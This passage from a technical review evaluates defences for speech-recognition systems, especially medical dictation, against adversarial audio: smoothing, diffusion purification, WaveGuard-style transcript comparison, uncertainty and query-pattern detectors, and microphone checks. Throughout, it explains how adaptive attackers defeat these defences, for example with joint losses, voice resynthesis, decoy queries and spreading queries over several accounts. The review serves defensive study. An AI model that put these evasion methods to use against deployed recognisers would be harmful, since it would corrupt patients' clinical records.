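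Smoothing has one attraction that the other cleaners lack, which is that it comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the noisy copies of a recording give a transcript within some chosen WER of a sentence with probability $p$. After an attacker adds $\delta$, the probability is still at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve, and $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared samples of the perturbation. The sum runs over the whole recording, so the guarantee gets weaker as recordings get longer. Take five seconds of audio (80,000 samples), noise at an SNR of 10 dB and $p = 99.9\%$. The guaranteed probability falls to one half once the perturbation reaches an SNR of about 49 dB. The attacks on fine-tuned models in *TransferBreaker* used up to 150 times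 as much power as that. Estimating $p$ with enough confidence also takes thousands of transcriptions per recording.

Even without the guarantee, the defence requires transcribing every recording 16 times. A hospital could add the noise itself and send all 16 copies to the vendor, but it would pay 16 times as much. ROVER also works best with the timing of each word, which a transcription service may not return.

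### Diffusion purification

Smoothing leaves the recogniser to deal with the noise. Diffusion purification removes it again with a generative model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic sound. AudioPure, the system that Wu and colleagues developed, uses a public model called DiffWave. DiffWave's training covers 200 levels of noise, from almost none to nothing else. AudioPure uses only the first few. It adds noise in one go:

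$$x_n = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}\; x_{\text{adv}} + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}\; z$$

Here $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversarial recording, $z$ is random noise, $n$ is the number of steps, and $\bar\alpha_n$ is a number just below 1 that shrinks as $n$ grows. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ then estimates the noise in the recording, and AudioPure subtracts part of it, going back one step at a time:

$$x_{n-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_n}}\left(x_n - \frac{\beta_n}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_n, n)\right) + \sigma_n z'$$

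The constants $\beta_n$ and $\alpha_n = 1-\beta_n$ set the amount of noise for each step, and the last term adds back a little new noise. With DiffWave's settings, three steps add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.024, on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1. In Wu and colleagues' main tests, the perturbation could change each sample by at most 0.002, so the noise was roughly 12 times as large. No trace of the perturbation is left for the network to use, so it fills in what speech usually sounds like.

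This worked well on spoken digits. Accuracy on clean audio fell from 100% to 97%. Accuracy was 84% under a 100-step adaptive attack that used gradients through the entire cleaning process, compared with 1% without a defence and 71% for a network trained on adversarial examples. Under the query-based FAKEBOB attack, accuracy was 86%, compared with 92% for the adversarially trained network.

Hiding a stronger perturbation takes more noise, which also obscures the speech. The table shows accuracy under a short adaptive attack of ten gradient steps.

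| Largest change per sample | No cleaning | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 3% | 94% | 89% | 84% | 67% |
| 0.004 | 0% | 76% | 86% | 83% | 66% |
| 0.008 | 0% | 27% | 85% | 84% | 68% |
| 0.016 | 0% | 0% | 53% | 69% | 63% |

The defender has to choose the number of steps without knowing how loud the attack will be. Spoken digits are also an easy case because there are only ten possible words. A damaged "seven" still sounds more like "seven" than like any other digit, whereas many drug names and numbers in a clinical letter sound alike.

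Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues tested the method on whole sentences in *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024). They used Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack against DeepSpeech on 900 Common Voice recordings, each one to seven seconds long. The attacker had the model's parameters but did not know about the purifier. Without cleaning, the model produced the attacker's exact sentence for 71% to 94% of the recordings, depending on their length. This fell to at most 1.27% after one diffusion step and to zero after two.

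Kühne and colleagues call this a complete defence, but it is complete only in keeping the attacker's chosen sentence out of the transcript. For the longest recordings, about 86% of the characters were right when unattacked audio was transcribed without cleaning. After two diffusion steps, the figure was 65% for unattacked audio and 40% for attacked audio. The hospital's transcript would no longer contain "I need a reservation for sixteen people", but it still wouldn't match what was dictated, so an attacker who only wanted to ruin it would have succeeded.

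Some of the damage may come from DiffWave. Both teams used the official version that generates speech without a text to guide it, and Wu and colleagues used the digit recordings from the DiffWave team's experiments. A generator trained mainly on single digits would have learned little about how a sentence should sound. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) mentions a later system, WavePurifier, that extends the method to longer speech by cleaning in several stages. The paper also notes that most diffusion cleaners treat every recording with the same strength, and it proposes adjusting the strength to each input. The proposal is meant for detecting synthetic voices, but a similar adjustment could reduce the damage to clean dictation.

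Speed is less of a problem. On a consumer graphics card, one diffusion step took 1.67 seconds for a six- or seven-second sentence, and five steps took 4.84. That is fast enough for dictation files and possibly for live speech.

### Cleaning audio crafted on a public base model

Most of these experiments gave the attacker the target's parameters. Nafez and colleagues tested two cleaners against an attacker who has only the public base model and never queries the target, a case that matters more for a vendor's private model. The cleaners were Kühne and colleagues' purifier, with its recommended settings, and CleanUNet, a speech denoiser built for ordinary background noise. The targets were two versions of Whisper medium, one fine-tuned on Polish and the other on Portuguese.

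| Cleaning step | Polish, clean | Polish, attacked | Portuguese, clean | Portuguese, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 86.7% | 12.5% | 83.6% |
| CleanUNet | 10.9% | 64.2% | 14.2% | 62.5% |
| Diffusion purifier | 23.1% | 51.8% | 29.4% | 54.4% |

CleanUNet barely affects clean speech, but under attack it still leaves well over half the words wrong. The purifier removes more of the attack but roughly doubles the errors on clean speech. In Portuguese, the purifier itself causes more than half of the errors that remain under attack, so they would occur even without an attacker.

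In Polish, the purifier raises WER by 13.5 points on clean recordings and lowers it by 34.9 points on attacked ones, so it reduces total errors only if more than about 28% of recordings are hostile. For Portuguese the threshold is about 37%. For CleanUNet it is 5% to 8%, which is still far more hostile audio than any hospital is likely to see. Half the words in attacked recordings are still wrong after cleaning, so neither cleaner would prevent the kind of rare disaster that might lead a defender to accept more routine errors. Training the recogniser itself on adversarial examples, the defence Nafez and colleagues propose, did much better in the same comparison.

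In other measurements, the purifier did far less harm. When Liao and colleagues put AudioPure in front of the small version of Whisper, the WER on clean English audiobooks rose only from 4.75% to 6.17%. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests used different languages, recordings and recognisers, and possibly different purifier settings. A hospital would have to measure how the purifier affects accuracy on its own dictation before switching it on.

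The attacker in Nafez and colleagues' comparison also didn't try to get past the cleaners. One who tried might succeed even without knowing which cleaner was used. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, optimised adversarial images through one public diffusion purifier, then tested them on systems with other purifiers, including filters, JPEG compression and several diffusion methods. The attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, with no queries to the targets. Effective purifiers seem to leave the same kinds of change in place. The study tested only images, and no comparable test for speech seems to exist yet. Every system also used the same classifier behind its purifier, which makes transfer easier than it would be against an unknown recogniser.

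### Resynthesising the voice

All the cleaners so far look for something added to the speech. In June 2026, Liao and colleagues published an attack that adds nothing to the recording and instead rebuilds the voice from slightly altered features. A public network, WavLM, converts the recording into a sequence of features that describe the sounds being spoken. The attacker changes these features a little, and a vocoder, a network that turns features into audio, speaks the result:

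$$x_{\text{adv}} = V(E(x) + \delta), \qquad \frac{\|\delta\|_F}{\|E(x)\|_F} \le 0.1$$

$E$ is the feature extractor and $V$ is the vocoder. The limit keeps the change to at most a tenth of the overall size of the features. The optimisation runs on the small version of Whisper and takes about ten seconds per recording. It makes the correct transcript as unlikely as possible while penalising jittery features and unusual high-frequency sound.

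Liao and colleagues first tested the audio on the same small Whisper model with different cleaning steps in front of it, including WaveGuard, which uses standard signal transformations. MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM are variants of PGD that use momentum and steadier gradients to improve transfer to other models. None of the attacks accounted for the cleaning.

| Attack | No cleaning | Low-pass filter | WaveGuard | AudioPure |
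|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 6.45% | 6.76% | 6.17% |
| PGD | 61.06% | 16.28% | 15.47% | 8.38% |
| MI-FGSM | 77.65% | 39.24% | 32.25% | 27.33% |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.84% | 42.04% | 55.36% | 42.38% |
| Resynthesised voice | 75.43% | 68.39% | 57.03% | 70.86% |

AudioPure almost completely removes the PGD perturbation but has almost no effect on the resynthesised voice. The gap between 8.4% and 70.9% slightly overstates the novelty of the resynthesis attack, because VMI-FGSM, which perturbs the waveform as PGD does, still reached 42.4% through AudioPure. Against WaveGuard, the two attacks performed almost equally well.

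A likely reason for the failure is that the limit applies to the features and not to the waveform. A vocoder rebuilds every sample, so the new recording can differ from the original by far more than the noise AudioPure adds. The new recording is also speech throughout, so a generative model that pulls audio towards normal speech would probably change it little. Resynthesis alone doesn't confuse Whisper. When Liao and colleagues removed the part of the loss that attacks the transcript, the WER was only 6.6%.

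The same test in Mandarin gave similar results, but some of the figures look wrong. With AudioPure, the character error rate was 27.67% on clean recordings and 5.96% on recordings altered by one of the older attacks. An attack should not make speech easier to transcribe, so it is safer to rely on the English results.

All the figures in the table come from attacks on the surrogate itself with a cleaning step in front of it, so the attacker knew the recogniser's exact parameters and was unaware only of the cleaning. On models the attacker hadn't used, the attack was weaker but still serious. Without any defence, the WER was 52.96% on Whisper large, 42.12% on a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser and 39.80% on a HuBERT one. On HuBERT, it stayed above 30% with every defence tested. On wav2vec 2.0, a low-pass filter raised the WER to 48.24%.

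These attacks transfer better than most of those from Whisper to models of other designs, and the choice of features may be part of the reason. WavLM learns from untranscribed speech in much the same way as HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, so those models may rely on the same features. Liao and colleagues did not test commercial services or a privately fine-tuned medical model.

The resynthesised voice remained clear to people. Ten volunteers each judged two sets of 100 samples. In the first set, they compared clean and adversarial versions and heard no difference in 86% of the pairs. In the second, they heard only adversarial clips and noticed no distortion in 92% of them. They also transcribed what they heard, with a WER of 5.47%, close to Whisper's on clean audio.

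The transcription test is the best evidence because it measures whether listeners can make out the words, not their opinions of the sound quality. But Liao and colleagues give no human error rate for the clean recordings, and they don't say whether the volunteers had heard the clean version of a sentence before transcribing the altered one. If they had, they could have filled in unclear words from memory. The comparison of pairs also lacks a control in which both recordings are identical, which would show how often people imagine a difference. Software ratings of sound quality are consistent with the volunteers' results, at 2.95 for the altered speech and 3.07 for the original on one measure. Listeners probably still hear the original words in read English. This may not hold for mumbled dictation full of drug names, where a vocoder has to reproduce small differences between similar words.

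The attack also worked when the altered speech was played through a loudspeaker. Liao and colleagues played 100 sentences spoken by three people to smartphones indoors, and the WER was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for clean recordings played the same way. The attack is still unsuitable for a live consultation, because the new voice has to replace the original and the microphone in the room would also pick up the real speaker. It is much better suited to a stored dictation file, since someone with access can replace the whole recording with one that sounds the same.

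## Can malicious audio be detected from transcripts, output probabilities or query patterns?

A detector only has to flag a suspicious recording, not repair it, so that a person can listen to it or the clinician can dictate it again. Ordinary recordings go through unchanged unless the detector raises a false alarm. Which detectors a hospital can use depends on what its vendor provides. Some need only transcripts, which every customer gets, while others need the recogniser's internal probabilities or the vendor's record of past requests.

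The best-known detectors date from 2018 to 2023 and were tested on recognisers such as DeepSpeech, Kaldi, Google's Lingvo and wav2vec 2.0, so the published detection rates are weak evidence of how well they would work with Whisper or the commercial services of 2026. The attacks that evaded these detectors are more informative, because they depend mostly on the detector's logic.

### Transcribing the recording twice

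If someone slightly alters the sound of an ordinary recording, the transcript usually stays much the same, whereas a finely tuned perturbation often stops working. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, built a detector on this difference. It transcribes the recording $x$, applies a transformation $g$ such as a filter, transcribes the result, and flags the recording if

$$d\big(f(x),\, f(g(x))\big) > t, \qquad d(a,b) = \frac{\text{edits needed to turn } a \text{ into } b}{\max(|a|,\,|b|)}$$

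Here $f$ is the recogniser and $t$ is a threshold. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character, and the denominator is the length of the longer transcript.

In the example of the patient who says "I need urgent medical help", the altered recording is transcribed as "all is well no help needed". If the transformation destroys the perturbation and the second transcript is correct, turning one 26-character transcript into the other takes 22 edits, so $d = 22/26 \approx 0.85$. WaveGuard would flag this recording at any of its thresholds, which ranged from 0.26 to 0.48 depending on the recogniser and the transformation. But if the perturbation survives, both transcripts read "all is well no help needed", so $d = 0$ and the recording passes. A benign recording whose first transcript has "help" where the second has "held" gives $d = 1/26 \approx 0.04$ and correctly passes.

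A hospital could do this with any vendor's service, but it would need a second transcription. It would still use the transcript of the original recording, so the transformation wouldn't add errors to ordinary dictation.

Hussain and colleagues tested the detector on 100 Common Voice recordings and on adversarial versions of them made with four attacks. Three were targeted. One was Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, and the other two were attacks on Lingvo, one that hides the perturbation under louder sounds and one built to survive being played in a room. The fourth was an untargeted universal perturbation against DeepSpeech. All four attackers had the recogniser's parameters but ignored the detector.

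| Transformation | Accuracy, targeted attacks | Accuracy, universal perturbation | Perturbation size at which an adaptive attack broke the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the sampling rate to 6 kHz, then restore it | 100% | 88% | 342 |
| Round every sample to 6 bits | 95–99% | 88% | 215 |
| Weaken the lowest and highest frequencies | 99.5–100% | 86% | 92 |
| Convert to a Mel spectrogram and back | 100% | 92% | 2,461 |
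| Linear predictive coding (LPC) | 100% | 83% | 2,167 |

LPC describes speech with a simple model of the vocal tract and resynthesises it from that description. The last column gives the average size of the largest change to any sample, where samples range from −32,768 to 32,768. Without a detector, the attack needed a change of 81.

Hussain and colleagues report that, for two of the targeted attacks, a suitable threshold caught nearly all the adversarial recordings with no false alarms. But they tested only 100 clean recordings, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%.

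In one example from the attack built for room playback, the perturbation survived rounding to 6 bits. The speaker had said something about sand pits, but the attacker's text was "hey google cancel my medical appointment", and after rounding Lingvo still wrote "hey de laggle cancel my medical appointment". That transcript differs from the attacker's text by 6 edits over 43 characters, or about 0.14. The threshold for that transformation is 0.26, so the detector would have let the recording through.

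### An attacker who knows about the second transcript

An adaptive attacker looks for a perturbation that produces the chosen text $y^*$ with and without the transformation:

$$\min_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y^*\big) + \mathcal{L}\big(f(g(x+\delta)),\, y^*\big)$$

When Hussain and colleagues tried this themselves, the three simplest transformations gave almost no protection. The attacker only had to raise the perturbation from 81 to 92 to defeat the filter.

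Many papers on detection measure performance with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen adversarial recording as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Against the adaptive attack, rounding to 6 bits scored 0.11, so the adversarial recordings usually looked more consistent than the clean ones.

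The Mel spectrogram and LPC were much harder to defeat, requiring a perturbation more than 25 times as large as the one that fooled the undefended recogniser. Its peak was 15% to 18% of the speech's loudest sample, which a listener would hear. At a smaller perturbation limit of 500, which Hussain and colleagues still describe as fairly perceptible, the AUC was 0.97 for the Mel spectrogram and 0.94 for LPC.

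These figures depend on how strong the attack was. The team first attacked LPC with BPDA, the gradient approximation that Prescott and colleagues tried on neural codecs, and the detector caught every adversarial recording, even when the perturbation was louder than the speech. When the team used accurate gradients, the same detector failed against perturbations less than a seventh of that size. A better attack might lower the figures in the table further.

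Hussain and colleagues argue that an attacker can get past LPC only by changing the speech sounds themselves, which should be audible. Liao and colleagues' resynthesis attack weakens this argument, because it alters features of the speech and listeners still heard the original words. But Liao and colleagues used WaveGuard's transformations only to clean the audio. They didn't compare the transcripts from before and after the transformation, which might both be wrong but still differ enough to reveal the attack.

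The adaptive test also covered only targeted attacks. An attacker who just wants the transcript to be wrong has more freedom, because any wrong text works as long as it is similar in both versions.

Hussain and colleagues also amplified perturbations made for DeepSpeech without a detector and tested them on DeepSpeech with the detector. The Mel and LPC versions of the detector still classified at least 97% of recordings correctly. The researchers call this a transfer attack, but both models were DeepSpeech, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would handle audio crafted on a different recogniser.

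### Comparing the beginning with the whole

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, proposed a detector that transcribes the first part of the unaltered recording, typically half, and compares the result with an equally long piece from the start of the full transcript. Speech recognisers use context, so a perturbation tuned to the complete recording may fail when half of it is missing.

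The recognizer transcribed one clean recording as "then good bye said the rats and they went home". It transcribed the first half alone as "then good bye said the raps", which differs from the start of the full transcript by one letter. It transcribed an adversarial version as "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", but the first half of that version alone as "he goes cancer".

The tests used Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, with 50 recordings from each of two collections. The detector had an AUC of 0.93 on one collection and 0.94 on the other. It also detected all the recordings the team had from CommanderSong, an attack on Kaldi that hides commands in music. A small neural network trained to tell clean recordings from adversarial ones had AUCs of only 0.65 and 0.71. Yang and colleagues didn't test one-second voice commands, because recordings that short have too little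 context to compare.

Yang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own detector. Altering only the first half of the audio worked on 2% of recordings, and attacking the halves separately and joining them failed. Optimising the half and the whole together worked better, lowering the AUC to 0.61 when the attacker cut the recording at the same point as the defender. When the defender chose the point at random, the AUC was 0.89, or 0.79 if the attacker had prepared for three possible points. They concluded that the detector resisted adaptive attacks when the cut point was random.

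*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) overturned that conclusion less than two years later. It re-examined 13 defences, and this was the only one for speech. Some of Yang and colleagues' attacks had failed even with no limit on the perturbation, which was a warning sign because enough noise should eventually produce any result.

The new attack used almost the same loss, with the first part of the audio aimed at the beginning of the attacker's sentence:

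$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x'),\, y^*\big) + \mathcal{L}\big(f(x'_{\text{pre}}),\, y^*_{\text{pre}}\big)$$

Here $x'_{\text{pre}}$ is the first part of the altered audio and $y^*_{\text{pre}}$ is the matching part of the chosen text. The attack optimised for cuts at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the recording at once, and reduced the perturbation's volume only after every transcript matched its target. It produced the chosen sentence and fooled the random detector every time. On the scale used in WaveGuard's tests, the median perturbation was 46, compared with 41 for an undefended recogniser. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* attributes the difference from the earlier result to implementation details.

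These attackers had the recogniser's parameters, but ZQ-Attack got past the same kind of check on commercial services without any access to the target. It starts from a synthetic voice speaking the command, so the first half of the audio probably contains the first half of the command, as it would in ordinary speech.

### Asking a second recogniser

Engineers sometimes guard against software faults by running several independently written programs on the same input and comparing their answers. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) applies this method to speech recognition in a detector called MVP-EARS. If one recogniser transcribes a recording as "all is well no help needed" and another transcribes it as "I need urgent medical help", the distance between the transcripts is 0.85, and the detector flags the recording. The paper reports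 an accuracy of 99.88%.

Comparing recognisers' transcripts was a reasonable defence in 2018, because targeted attacks almost never worked on two different recognisers. MVP-EARS predicted that this would change and proposed training the detector in advance to catch attacks that transfer. ZQ-Attack is such an attack, and it also defeated a comparison between recognisers.

Two vendors' products may also be less independent than they appear. If both vendors fine-tuned Whisper, the recognisers may respond to the same small changes in the sound. A hospital that doesn't know where its vendors' models came from can't tell whether a second product is an independent check on the first.

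Comparing the two transcripts may work better against an untargeted attack. When Whisper fails, it tends to produce fluent text that nobody spoke, while CTC models tend to produce broken words, so a single perturbation that ruined both transcripts would be unlikely to cause the same errors in each. The detector could then flag the recording, but the hospital would still have no correct transcript.

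### Small changes and honest disagreement

In the tests of WaveGuard and temporal dependency, targeted attacks replaced the whole sentence with an unrelated one, which makes disagreement between transcripts easy to spot. An attacker who wants to harm a patient may need to change only one word. Suppose a doctor says "take two tablets" and the altered recording is transcribed as "take ten tablets". Even if the second transcript is correct, the two differ by 2 edits over 16 characters, a distance of 0.125, which is below all of WaveGuard's thresholds. In a letter of 1,200 characters, the same change would give a distance of less than 0.002.

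The MVP-EARS paper describes a related limit: its detector restricts attackers to texts that closely resemble what the person said. This is a strong restriction for a voice assistant, because "play some music" is very different from "open the front door". In a prescription, however, the most dangerous texts are often the ones that look most like the original.

A hospital could compare the transcripts word by word and flag any difference in a number, a drug name or a "no". It would also flag some differences that no attacker caused, since background noise changes transcripts and Whisper can return different texts for the same recording. WaveGuard's designers had to tolerate such disagreement too, and at a threshold of 0.48, almost half the characters can differ before the detector raises an alarm.

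A modern recogniser makes fewer mistakes on clear speech, which should allow a lower threshold. But among benign recordings, transcripts will tend to disagree most when the audio is noisy or the recogniser already transcribes the speaker badly. A single threshold would therefore flag some speakers far more often than others.

Untargeted attacks are harder to catch for a similar reason. They often leave parts of the original sentence in place, so the two transcripts differ less than when an attacker substitutes a completely new command. Hussain and colleagues explain their lower detection accuracy on the universal perturbation this way. A partly garbled transcript also looks like the result of ordinary noise.

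### Measuring the recogniser's uncertainty

Pizarro, Kolossa and Fisher (2023), in *DistriBlock*, look for attacks in the probabilities that a recogniser assigns to the tokens in its vocabulary at each step. Their idea is that a recogniser forced towards the wrong word will often spread its probability over more alternatives than usual. One way to measure this is entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{i} p_i \log p_i$$

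Suppose a recogniser has a vocabulary of four tokens. If it gives them probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, the entropy is about 0.17. If it gives them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the entropy is about 1.28. The second case looks more like an attack, although a mumbled word could also produce it.

DistriBlock records six quantities at each step: the entropy, the largest, smallest and median probability, and two measures of how much the probabilities change from one step to the next. It summarises each quantity over the recording in four ways, such as its average, which gives 24 scores. The simplest version of the detector needs no examples of attacks. It learns the normal range of one score from clean recordings and flags any recording that falls outside it. Other versions take a vote among several scores or feed all 24 into a small neural network.

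The tests used a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser and two encoder-decoder designs, in various combinations with English, German, Italian and Mandarin. They used 100 recordings of at most five seconds for each model and attack. Pizarro and colleagues also retested temporal dependency and noise flooding, an older detector that measures how much random noise it takes to change the output. The table gives the average AUC over seven models, against attackers who ignored the detector.

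| Detector | Targeted attack, clean speech | Targeted attack, noisy speech | Untargeted PGD | Untargeted genetic attack | Kenansville |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistriBlock, one score | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| DistriBlock, neural network | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Temporal dependency | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Noise flooding | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.82 |

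The first two columns use Carlini and Wagner's attack. "Noisy speech" means the benign recordings had background noise added, which makes them harder to tell from malicious ones.

A detector with an AUC of 0.87 can still raise many false alarms, which a hospital would notice. Pizarro and colleagues looked for thresholds that flagged at most 1% of clean recordings and still caught at least half the attacks. For the targeted attacks, the one-score version achieved this on average, with an accuracy of 91.6%. For the untargeted attacks, no such threshold existed for most models. Catching half of them meant flagging an average of 49% of clean recordings with the one-score version, 15% with the neural network and 52% with temporal dependency.

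The untargeted PGD attack gave WERs of 90% to 126%. Yet on the English transformer model, the one-score detector had an AUC of only 0.75, and the neural network, which was trained on targeted attacks, did little better than chance. A recogniser can evidently get nearly every word wrong without showing unusual uncertainty in its output. Pizarro and colleagues consider untargeted attacks less threatening, partly because people can hear the noise, but nobody will hear it in a stored dictation file that is never played back.

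An attacker who knew about the detector could also make the scores look normal. Pizarro and colleagues added a penalty for unusual scores to the attack's loss, and the detector's average accuracy fell to between 45% and 61%, where guessing gives 50%. These perturbations were much louder, though, so they proposed a second check that filters the audio and compares the transcripts before and after, much like WaveGuard. It classified 88% to 97% of recordings correctly, depending on the version of DistriBlock the attack was designed to beat.

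The attacker had prepared for the probability scores but not for this second check, the filter. Hussain and colleagues had already found that an adaptive attacker could get past a simple filter with only slightly more noise. An attacker who prepared for both checks might need a louder perturbation than for either one alone, but the published accuracy doesn't measure how much louder.

### Who can see the probabilities?

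A hospital can't calculate these scores if its speech recognition service returns only text. A single confidence figure for each word wouldn't be enough to calculate the entropy either, because the formula needs the probability of every possible token. Most hospitals would therefore have to ask a vendor about DistriBlock. It added only about 20 milliseconds per recording on a data-centre graphics card.

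If a vendor returned the probabilities so that customers could run the detector, it would also help attacks that rely on confidence scores, such as Devil's Whisper. The vendor could instead run the detector itself and add a warning to the transcript when the detector flags the audio. An attacker could still learn something from whether a warning appears, but much less than from the full probabilities.

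A hospital that runs its own copy of Whisper can read the probabilities directly. It would have to test the detector before relying on it, because Pizarro and colleagues' study did not include Whisper. The result of that test is hard to predict because Whisper tends to invent fluent text. Each invented word can follow naturally from the last, so the probabilities may look normal after the first few mistakes.

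### Watching for near-identical queries

An attack like Occam sends tens of thousands of slightly different versions of the same recording. Each may look harmless by itself, but the sequence doesn't resemble an ordinary customer's requests. Guo, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Universal Defense for Query-Based Audio Adversarial Attacks*, proposed that the service look for such sequences.

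Their system keeps the last 75 recordings in memory and reduces each to a fingerprint. As in apps that identify songs, the fingerprint lists the strongest peaks in the spectrogram and the times at which they occur. Small perturbations hardly change it. For each new recording with fingerprint $u$, the system calculates

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{75} \alpha_i\, \frac{u \cdot v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v_i\|}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{75} \alpha_i = 1$$

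where $v_i$ are the stored fingerprints and $\alpha_i$ are weights meant to limit the influence of unusual queries. The fraction is close to 1 when two fingerprints are nearly the same. If the weighted average $s$ exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm, and the vendor can warn or block the account. Guo and colleagues set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of the ordinary recordings in their collections of songs and audiobook speech. Recordings from one clinician on one microphone may resemble each other more than these do, so the rate of false alarms could be higher in a hospital.

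The table shows the share of checks that raised an alarm, with one check for every 75 queries. The last three columns are for an attacker who mixes in unrelated recordings as decoys.

| Attack | Queries per adversarial example | No decoys | 40% decoys | 50% decoys | 60% decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommanderSong (music) | About 300 | 98.0% | 76.2% | 76.2% | 5.4% |
| Devil's Whisper (music) | About 150 | 84.7% | 57.2% | 33.5% | 0% |
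| Masking attack on Lingvo (speech) | About 5,000 | 84.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% | 3.0% |
| Carlini and Wagner (speech) | About 1,000 | 82.5% | 81.0% | 80.3% | 0% |

Guo and colleagues report an average above 90%. Without decoys, the average across the four attacks is 87.3%, and it rises to 93.7% only if the system adds a little noise to every recording. Silences in speech have no peaks for the fingerprint to record, and the noise adds some.

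These percentages understate the method's usefulness in one respect, because a vendor needs only one alarm to start an investigation. The Carlini and Wagner attack set off about 11 alarms in 13 checks. If alarms are this frequent, a long attack will almost certainly be noticed.

The choice of attacks is a more serious problem, because three of the four are white-box. A white-box attacker would run every trial on their own computer, so the vendor would never see the sequence of queries that the detector is supposed to recognise. Only Devil's Whisper was designed for commercial services, and it had the fewest queries and the weakest results with decoys. Guo and colleagues list Occam in their survey but did not test the system on it.

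An attacker who makes 60% of the queries decoys also needs only 2.5 times as many in total, although Guo and colleagues argue that using enough decoys would dramatically raise the attacker's costs. By their count, Devil's Whisper would need about 375 queries instead of 150, and Occam about 75,000 instead of 30,000. An attacker could also spread the queries over several accounts if the vendor checks each account separately.

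An attack that makes few queries may not need decoys. Kenansville, for example, can find a suitable filter setting in about ten attempts. In a memory of 75 recordings, those ten similar ones would make up only 13%, as if the other 87% were decoys.

Only the vendor can monitor query patterns properly. A hospital can check the requests from its own account, but an attacker who signs up as a separate customer will appear only in the vendor's logs.

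Zero-query attacks leave no query pattern even in those logs, because the target receives only the finished recording, with no earlier versions to compare it with. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that attacks that generate an adversarial example in a single step are a challenge for their method. If someone has altered a stored dictation file, the request also comes from the hospital's own account, at the usual time and in the doctor's voice.

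## Can a medical system check who or what produced the sound?

Some defences examine how the sound reached the microphone. They reject a voice that comes from a loudspeaker or from the wrong side of the room, even if the words are plausible. They need nothing from the recogniser, unlike defences that use transcripts, output probabilities or query logs, so a hospital could run them before sending audio to a vendor's service. But the hospital has to control the microphone, and often needs more than one.

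In 2022, Panwar and colleagues proposed DeepAdversaryDefense, which applies this idea to medical speech recognition. They claim that it stops malicious audio "even if the adversary has no access to the underlying model". It transcribes only recordings that pass two checks.

### Low frequencies and direction

The spectral check measures how much of the sound's power lies between 85 Hz and 2 kHz:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{f=85\,\mathrm{Hz}}^{2\,\mathrm{kHz}} A^2(f)}{\sum_{f} A^2(f)}$$

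Here $A(f)$ is the amplitude at frequency $f$. Most of the power in a human voice is at low frequencies, which small loudspeakers reproduce poorly. Suppose a voice has 99 units of power in the low-frequency band and 1 unit above it, so $R = 0.99$. If a phone's loudspeaker reproduces only 20 of the 99 units but all of the 1 unit above the band, $R$ falls to 20/21, or about 0.95. A threshold between the two values would separate the person from the phone.

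The direction check uses two microphones. Sound from one side reaches the nearer microphone slightly earlier, and the delay gives the angle between the sound's path and the line joining the microphones:

$$\alpha = \arccos\left(\frac{\Delta N \, v_0}{D_0 \, f_s}\right)$$

$\Delta N$ is the delay in samples, $v_0$ is the speed of sound, $D_0$ is the distance between the microphones and $f_s$ is the number of samples per second. For example, a delay of 10 samples at 16,000 samples per second lasts 0.625 milliseconds. Sound moving at 343 m/s travels about 21.4 cm in that time. If the microphones are 0.5 m apart, dividing 21.4 cm by that distance gives about 0.43, which is the cosine of an angle of about 65 degrees. Someone directly in front of the pair would produce no delay and an angle of 90 degrees.

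How precisely the system can measure direction depends heavily on the microphone spacing. If the microphones were only 5 cm apart, a delay of one sample would give the same 65 degrees, and two samples would give 31. Counting mirror images, the system could distinguish only five directions unless it estimated fractions of a sample. Two microphones also can't measure distance, so a loudspeaker on the line between the doctor and the microphones gives the same angle as the doctor.

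### The evidence for DeepAdversaryDefense

Panwar and colleagues trained their model on TIMIT, a standard collection of English sentences read aloud, which contains no consultations or medical dictation. TIMIT is usually distributed with one audio channel per sentence, so there is no delay between microphones to measure. The paper describes no other recordings, so it does not test the direction check.

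They tried only the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a white-box attack that amounts to a single large step of PGD. A single step is about the weakest attack of this kind, so surviving it is much poorer evidence of resistance to weaker attackers than surviving a strong white-box attack would be. FGSM also alters a digital file rather than playing sound through a loudspeaker or from the wrong direction, so it doesn't create the physical differences that the two checks look for.

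Under this attack, the model had a WER of 33.5%. Panwar and colleagues don't report its WER on clean speech, the size of the perturbation or the WER without the defence, so we can't tell whether the attack badly damaged a good recogniser or had no effect on a mediocre one.

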